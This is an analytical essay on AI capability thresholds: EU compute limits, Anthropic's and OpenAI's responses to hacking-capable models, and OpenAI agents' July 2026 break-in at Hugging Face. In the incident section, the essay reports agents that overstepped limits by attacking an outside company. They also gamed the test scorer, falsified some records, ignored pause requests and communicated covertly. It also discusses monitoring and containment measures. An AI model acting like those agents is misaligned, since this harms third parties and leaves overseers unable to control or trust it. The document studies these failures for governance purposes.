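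These estimates come from outside the company and cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's. But the pattern extends beyond these two models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some models used more without clearly outperforming those models.

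Part of this gap may have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then clearly raise total training compute. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That total would still exclude the compute a model uses to answer questions.

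### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute limits can reply that nobody should expect the limits to detect a particular ability. Koessler and colleagues recommended using compute only as a first filter. Toh and Jain want it to set "a floor, not a ceiling", and would rely mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities to decide which models need the tightest control. On this view, the limit of 10^25 operations determines who must test models for these abilities.

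The AI Act fits this description, since passing the limit leads to evaluation, not a ban. The limit also seems to have picked out the right companies. In a statement issued with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the experts who led the chapter's drafting named o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose providers had the extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement. The American limit of 10^26 operations would probably have done worse. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so o3 would fall below the American limit if it used less than three times as much.

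The reply is weaker on timing, because once a model has passed the limit, further gains in ability trigger no new notification. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a company that adds reasoning to a model already above 10^25 has not made a new one. The change would have to be caught through the company's duty to assess risks continuously, for which the code of practice suggests computation at the time of answering as one trigger for extra tests.

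The first two of the four questions for judging a threshold have favourable answers here. Researchers had known the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting since 2022, and they had plenty of mathematics and programming tests. But the improvement triggered no compute limit before OpenAI announced it with its own test results. It could not have triggered the European limit, whose duties took effect only in August 2025. Even if those duties had been in force, measured training compute would have barely changed as the test scores jumped. The limits missed the improvement because they used training compute as a proxy for capability, not because people had failed to imagine the ability.

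A first filter must also catch the models that need testing. One of the Act's explanatory recitals calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's capabilities and risk. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had reported that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermined compute limits. The Commission can designate a capable model below the limit, but only after somebody notices what it can do, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the company.

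Meanwhile, the threshold covers more models than its designers wanted. The experts behind the safety chapter assumed when writing it that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also exempt more of those that get unusual ability from modest compute. Lowering it would catch those models along with many ordinary ones. No single figure can fix both errors, because the ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute now varies so much with the training method.

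A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring ability directly. It would combine scores on general tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one number, weighting them by a statistical method similar to the one Ruan and colleagues used to forecast jumps, and set the threshold relative to an existing model. This number would probably have risen with o1, which improved most in mathematics and programming. But it would cover only the abilities in the chosen tests, which the study proposes updating every six months, and it would lose much of the early notice that makes compute thresholds attractive.

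A sensible arrangement would use both a training-compute limit and a general ability score. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving expensive safety tests for models that pass a preset capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. The compute limit could give early notice, and the ability score could then catch efficient models that fall below the compute limit. Neither would identify a new danger, so the safety tests that follow would still have to find it.

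### What changed in 2026

The European figure is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026. Amendments to the AI Act took effect that day, but they did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The Commission had been under pressure to act for at least a year. In 2025, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported revising the limit and letting companies rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to inform member states about an update that September.

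In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission keeps to that order, it may change the threshold before it develops the capability measures that would make the threshold less important.

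Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the European Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the limit within months. That month, the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still presented the 2025 guidelines and did not mention a revision. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines.

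## Hacking ability under two company policies: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company can use a compute limit to identify new models that deserve closer testing, but it must still test for particular dangers and decide how to respond. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found that one of its new models was far better at hacking than earlier ones. OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability in 2023 and had promised to act if a model reached it. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, but the company still decided not to offer its model to the public.

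Both companies describe hacking ability in terms of vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. A system is "hardened" if its makers have taken special care to protect it.

### What Anthropic's policy said about hacking

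Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to security work, hoping they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A footnote in the card states that the decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.

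The policy could not easily have required it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, sets four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by them could lead to a global catastrophe, and the last covers AI that automates research. None covers hacking. An appendix adds that Anthropic remains free to hold back a model in circumstances that the policy doesn't mention, and it used that freedom in April. (The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three more versions between then and July.)

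Before Mythos, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had already named "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed investigation, and its examples included discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. It also said that Anthropic would consider giving users different levels of access to a model with this ability, or releasing it in phases. This comes close to describing both what Mythos could do and how Anthropic handled it.

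But the entry set no threshold and required no particular safeguards. Anthropic explained that it didn't yet know where the threshold should be, and that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary if the same ability helped defenders. In the meantime, it would consult experts, test its models and record any notable results. The testing could happen before or after release, so Anthropic could have sold a model before testing its hacking ability and still complied with the entry.

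Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos to wide use by its staff. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls it "kind of wild" that the new policy had no major category for hacking when the company already knew about the model. The dates confirm that Anthropic knew about the model, but it doesn't say when it discovered the hacking ability, and in February it may have known only that Mythos was strong in general. Still, Anthropic had described this kind of ability in writing nine months earlier, so it can't have left hacking out because nobody had thought of it.

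### How Anthropic found out what Mythos could do

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal use began after the reviewers were satisfied that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. The review covered how the model itself would behave, while Anthropic used its hacking tests to assess what a hostile user could do with it.

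Several of those tests were too easy. Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models, and was considering whether to stop reporting such tests.

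CyberGym, a harder benchmark, tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability in real software from a rough description. Mythos succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model. Taken alone, this result would have looked like steady progress.

In a test on the Firefox browser, by contrast, Mythos succeeded far more often than any earlier Claude model. Working with Mozilla, Firefox's maker, Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find vulnerabilities in the browser, but Opus turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic built the test from the old version, using 50 groups of crashes with five attempts at each.

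Almost every success in the 250 attempts relied on the same two flaws, so the attempts were less independent than they appear. When Anthropic removed these flaws, Mythos still outperformed Opus 4.6. Across both versions of the test, Mythos exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's outer defences, so a success did not amount to taking over a fully protected computer. The stronger claim, about zero-days in real operating systems and browsers, comes from separate work on software whose owners had authorised it.

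Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Mythos to hack. It describes training the model on public web pages, other datasets and text written by other models, then training it further to be an assistant that keeps to the company's stated values, but it doesn't mention hacking exercises. Elsewhere it attributes the model's general gains to particular advances by its human researchers, which it keeps confidential. Knowing whether Mythos was trained to hack would help show how surprising the leap was, because a company has reason to track an ability it trains for from the start but may get hacking as a by-product of improving programming and reasoning.

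Anthropic says that late in the evaluation it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities and overestimating how well it could monitor their written reasoning. It was not confident that it had found every such problem. Mythos had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests that give clear scores. For the remaining judgements, the company relied more on noisy performance trends and the subjective impressions of its staff.

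These weaknesses are relevant to how Anthropic applied its four thresholds. It treated the sabotage threshold as applicable to Mythos, as it was to some earlier models. It found it hard to be confident about the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied safeguards against that danger. It concluded that Mythos had not reached the other two, but it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The decision to withhold Mythos is better supported, because a working exploit shows that the model can produce one, whatever errors the evaluators made elsewhere.

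### How OpenAI defined "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI set out four levels of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The 2025 revision kept the top two and changed their wording and their consequences:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
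| Critical ability | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects" by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the exploits need only work in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Rule at High | No release unless safeguards bring the rating down to Medium | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
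| Rule at Critical | No further development unless safeguards bring the rating down to High | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Taken literally, the 2023 requirement of exploits "across all software projects" was impossible to prove, because one program the model couldn't exploit would have been a counterexample. Evaluators can show that a model breaks into many systems, though OpenAI doesn't say how many are required. OpenAI also softened its reasoning, writing in 2023 that exploits for all software "would lead to catastrophe" and in 2025 that they "could".

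The revision made Critical, the highest level, easier to reach and loosened the requirements for releasing a model that reaches it. Under the older rules, OpenAI could release such a model only after retesting it with safeguards in place and rating it Medium. Under the newer rules, OpenAI can release a model it still rates Critical if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

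OpenAI anticipated that its models could reach the High level. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it expected this trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach High. It also defined the level more concretely, as a model that can write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

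In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards with each subsequent launch. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. Internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and hacking, and experts had also assessed the model. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI could act on strong preliminary results without first proving that Astra met the definition of Critical.

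OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

The threshold does not account for everything that happened that month. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security in response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra. A later statement attributes the pause to the incident alone.

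The finding of 7 August did lead OpenAI to tighten its precautions. The company had required monitoring when its strongest models used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It now extended this to every use of Astra with tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored.

OpenAI continued Astra training and evaluations that met the new requirements, while many other tasks remained on hold. The framework calls for a halt once a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Continuing may have been consistent with that rule, either because OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical or because it regarded its new requirements as the specified safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say which reading it adopted.

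On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared that the model had reached Critical. It gave several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have met some of those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two zero-days along the way.
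- In assessments led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

The second test deserves more weight than the first because it addresses the possibility that the model had already seen the answers. The experts' results come closest to the definition because they involve unknown flaws in hardened software. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and apart from the benchmark results, the statement describes success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence. From what it published, Astra clearly had the right kind of ability, but whether that ability extended to enough systems was a matter of judgement.

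By then OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It judged its safeguards strong enough for release, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first and to widen access for defenders later. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors would have to stop the requests that Astra didn't refuse.

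Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

CNA reported that on 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find software flaws and write exploits for them. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, and to help write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

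These numbers are far larger than any OpenAI had published about Astra in September. But they cover only two pieces of software, and they describe what researchers achieved with the model's help, while half of the Critical definition requires a model to work without human intervention. OpenAI said it would extend access over the following weeks to all customers it had approved for authorised attack testing. A Critical rating no longer prevented the company from selling a product designed for hacking, as long as it chose the buyers.

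### Whether the leap was new

Mythos completed some simulated attacks that no earlier model had completed. Anthropic had outside testers try an early version on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. An attacker must complete a series of linked steps on different machines to reach a goal such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Anthropic reports that Mythos was the first model to finish one of these private ranges from beginning to end. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more.

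The testers also found that Mythos failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems. It could escape from a poorly configured sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program), but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked many of the protections that real networks have. Anthropic concluded that the model could, on its own, attack small company networks with weak security.

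Mythos was still improving when it reached the maximum amount of text the testers allowed it to write, so a larger allowance might have produced more successes. Even these failures therefore don't establish an upper limit on its hacking ability.

The ability looks less sudden on finer measures. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores had nearly tripled in three months before Mythos existed as a product, and the gain on CyberGym was moderate. The Firefox test gives a more direct hint that an earlier, weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, already had part of the skill. Sonnet did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet recognised those flaws as the best candidates but wasted its effort on them because it couldn't exploit them. With those flaws gone, it explored others and had more success.

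If so, Sonnet could do an early step of the task but failed at a later one. This fits the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues described for arithmetic. An attack on a network has many more steps at which a model can fail.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chances here. If Opus 4.6's two successes came in 300 attempts, 100 independent attempts would have given an attacker about a 49% chance of at least one working exploit. The attempts probably were not independent, because the models often returned to the same flaws.

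Another way to judge the leap is to ask whether Mythos was ahead of the general trend in AI. Anthropic combined results from many benchmarks into one number per model, adapting an index that Epoch AI had developed. It fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it, and compared their slopes:

slope ratio = (rate of improvement after the date) / (rate of improvement before it).

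A ratio of 1 would mean that progress had continued at its old pace. Anthropic obtained ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date it chose. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to see how far the scores moved. It also repeated the analysis for past release dates, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears.

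Despite these checks, it is reasonable to think that Mythos was near the old trend in general ability. Its error bars are large, and Anthropic says a different sensible choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its position. A single model is also weak evidence of a new trend, and the company doesn't claim to know whether the faster pace will last. Someone setting a threshold can infer little from such a wide range of ratios about when the next model will reach a given level.

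A general index averages over many kinds of test, so a model can stay close to the overall trend even as its hacking ability becomes useful to attackers. For Mythos, the index gives some evidence of unusually fast general progress, and the cyber ranges give firmer evidence that it could complete attacks that had defeated its predecessors. Experts had already recognized hacking as a possible danger, and OpenAI had been preparing for models at this level since at least December 2025.

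### What the written threshold changed

Mythos would probably have met one of OpenAI's thresholds. It discovers and exploits zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance, which fits the 2025 description of High, a level that includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. By the standard OpenAI applied to Astra in August, Anthropic might also have had trouble ruling out Critical. Either level would have required safeguards before release. Anthropic could have written a similar threshold in 2025, when it described the ability and had tests for it.

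Yet Anthropic restricted its model more tightly. It kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI planned to sell a Critical model to the public with its most dangerous abilities restricted. This doesn't show which company was more careful, because almost five months separated the two decisions, and in that time OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards on which its release depended. Anthropic planned to block forbidden hacking requests in later models for general use, but it monitored its Mythos partners' requests without blocking them so that they could do security work.

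OpenAI's threshold made a clearer difference before release. It gave the company a reason to announce its doubts while Astra was still in development and to extend its monitoring at once. Anthropic had let its staff use an early version of Mythos for about six weeks before the public learned what the model could do. Anthropic chose to hold a 24-hour review as a precaution because the model seemed strong in general, but none of its policy's four thresholds tied a review to hacking ability.

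A written level still leaves the developer discretion. OpenAI had to judge whether Astra had succeeded against enough systems to count as "many" and whether its safeguards were good enough. An internal advisory group makes recommendations on such questions, but OpenAI's leaders may reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The company had also rewritten the level once and, by August, planned to go beyond the framework that contained it.

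Thezvi argues from the Mythos case that if Anthropic can be trusted to do the sensible thing, it will do so without an instruction from its policy, and if it can't, the policy won't protect anyone. He is right that a voluntary policy can't bind a company determined to ignore it. But a threshold written in advance can help when a company isn't reckless but is unsure what to do, with a competitor close behind and a finished model ready to sell. It gives people inside the company something to appeal to and lets outsiders see when the company departs from it. Anthropic gave outsiders no such threshold for hacking. If it had put Mythos on general sale in April, its policy would have required it to publish an updated account of the risks, but the sale would not have broken any commitment tied to hacking ability.

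## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI judged the hacking ability of Mythos and Astra mainly from tests. In July 2026, between those two cases, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models also cooperated without permission and spent days trying to beat a scoring program, which hacking skill alone doesn't explain. OpenAI's written thresholds covered the hacking but not these other behaviors.

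### What happened

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent (one running copy of a model, with its own tools and task) to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They obtained credentials, limited private data and some of the company's private code.

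Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company received an alert about unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. Hugging Face had therefore announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. This was so much text that they had to rely on AI agents for most of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their report gives a formal starting date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from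 7 July or later. The account of how the behaviour arose during training, in May and June, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Hacking skill

Two models took part in the break-in. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of it. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking, played a smaller part. A third model, from the same family as Astra but with different post-training, had no part in the attack on Hugging Face but gained control of some of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

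OpenAI had named hacking in its framework and had a test for it, which the agents were taking at the time. The framework's entry on High hacking ability also described something close to this accident. In it, OpenAI warned that a model able to act for long periods without direction, and to get past sandboxes or monitoring, could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

But nobody was monitoring these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he said. In its August statement, OpenAI gives the compatible reason that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous.

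Under any policy that matches safeguards to measured ability, developers first test a new model with some protections removed, before they know which safeguards it needs. They can avoid this problem by assuming the highest plausible rating until the tests rule it out. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August, but it had not done so with the research model.

The framework did require protection against misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, once a model with High hacking ability was in "large-scale internal deployment". It is unclear whether this requirement applied, because only a few employees used the research model but thousands of copies were running, and OpenAI may not have counted a test as deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had already called the proposed protections against misalignment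 inadequate.

### Whether the attack already met the Critical level

Neither model in the July attack was rated Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that rating. But the attack comes close to meeting the written definition of Critical.

The agents fell short of the half of the threshold that concerns zero-day exploits. It requires exploits in "many" systems, and they found previously unknown flaws only in Hugging Face's systems and in a software service OpenAI used. The incident is a much better fit for the other half, which describes a new kind of attack carried out from a general goal. OpenAI had given the agents test questions, and they chose an outside target and broke into it with no human direction. OpenAI's report describes the environments they attacked as hardened, and calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

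There are two reasons to hesitate. The agents relied partly on other people's security lapses, so Hugging Face may have been less hardened than the definition is meant to require. The definition also refers to "a model", whereas this attack involved hundreds of copies and far more computation than OpenAI's customers can use. The second objection seems weak to me in terms of safety, since anyone who can run one copy and has enough money can run hundreds.

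The event probably met this half of the definition before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Such a rating requires a halt. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and restricted access to the model's files, but it did so because of the break-in rather than a Critical rating.

### Cooperation among agents

OpenAI had no threshold for agents that cooperate without permission. The framework also lists "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not set levels for. One is "undermining safeguards", and its examples include a model colluding with the models that oversee it. Another is the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. Neither describes agents that have separate tasks and set up their own means of communication.

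Cooperation itself was not new. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In May, during a training run without that tool, an agent missing a file it needed left a note in a shared internal service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this habit to training with the official tool, whose effects had carried over to settings where OpenAI had not allowed cooperation. Further training then reinforced the habit.

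After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that had contributed to the research model. Overall, unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Evaluators could therefore have anticipated the property, but only if they had known to count the serious cases separately. Detecting the progress that Wei and colleagues found behind flat BIG-bench scores also depended on knowing what to measure, although those researchers already had the right tasks.

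In July the agents together achieved things that, according to Wijk and colleagues, none could have achieved alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. A test that scores each agent separately would not measure what they can do together.

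The agents did not always act in unison, though. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, writing that the attack was unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others dropped their objections too easily. One had reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

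OpenAI staff saw the cooperation well before the attack. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the same board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled a larger security incident on 5 July did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

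### Pursuit of the score

Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems sometimes earn a high score without doing the intended task, which they call reward hacking. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. By July 2026, reward hacking by AI agents was familiar too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies.

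OpenAI studied reward hacking and had ways to detect it, but its framework did not list reward hacking. The nearest entry is "sandbagging", which the framework defines as behaving differently in tests than in real conditions. Taken literally, this definition covers a model that cheats to get a higher score. But OpenAI planned to respond by drawing out more of the model's ability or assuming a higher score, which makes sense only for a model that underperforms.

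Some of the ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions, though it also reports that many kept going because of the supposed check. OpenAI's version of the test never included that check, so the agents could have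 submitted their answers days earlier for the same score.

The agents also tried to disguise what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see, and that it found little sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, sees a much larger danger. In lectures he published with Wiblin, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not aim to take over or treat humans as obstacles. These differences are large, but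 the agents acquired access, helpers and means of concealment while pursuing only a test score.

Capability thresholds are poorly suited to reward hacking, which is a tendency rather than an ability. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's ordinary products. A limit on this tendency would therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

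### A failure of containment

A better list of properties might not have prevented the breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the breach as a failure to monitor the agents and act on evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports several missed warnings. On this view, a company should contain any model that runs its own code, whatever its rating, and stop a run when containment fails.

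The record supports much of this. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It had fixed the known flaws but left the agents unmonitored. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Delaying the restart or monitoring the agents would not have required a new threshold.

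The argument is less convincing about the warnings in May and June. The staff who noticed agents exchanging messages had to decide for themselves whether it was serious. A written rule to stop any run in which supposedly isolated agents communicate would have required them to act in May, without any measure of capability. OpenAI would have had to think of such a rule first, but a company that trains its models to cooperate has good reason to ask whether they might do so without being told to.

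### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The rule would probably cover the July research model, given its similarity to Sol. But it still depends on a capability threshold, so OpenAI could again leave out a model that it underestimates.

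According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test favors the new system because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An event on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

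In the same month OpenAI introduced a separate framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that, unlike the 2025 list of thresholds, the framework explicitly includes models that coordinate with other models. In one of the six cases OpenAI published with it, models used an internal software repository as a message board during training, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The framework prioritises new mechanisms and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, so it can cover behaviour that nobody has listed. However, it only governs what OpenAI tells the public and does not determine when OpenAI must stop.

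On 18 November OpenAI described its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. OpenAI no longer trains its most advanced models in environments connected to the live internet, and it tests whether isolated agents can communicate. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, adds that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after the September event. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

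OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release and to reflect what future models can do. By early December it appeared not to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which it says the company will keep using for the most serious risks. The thresholds in force are therefore still those of April 2025, which include none for cooperation among agents.

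## Models that recognise when they are being tested

A property such as unauthorised cooperation among agents can go unnoticed because nobody has written a test for it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can cause wider problems because companies use tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. This awareness can distort the results even for abilities that experts identified long ago and test carefully.

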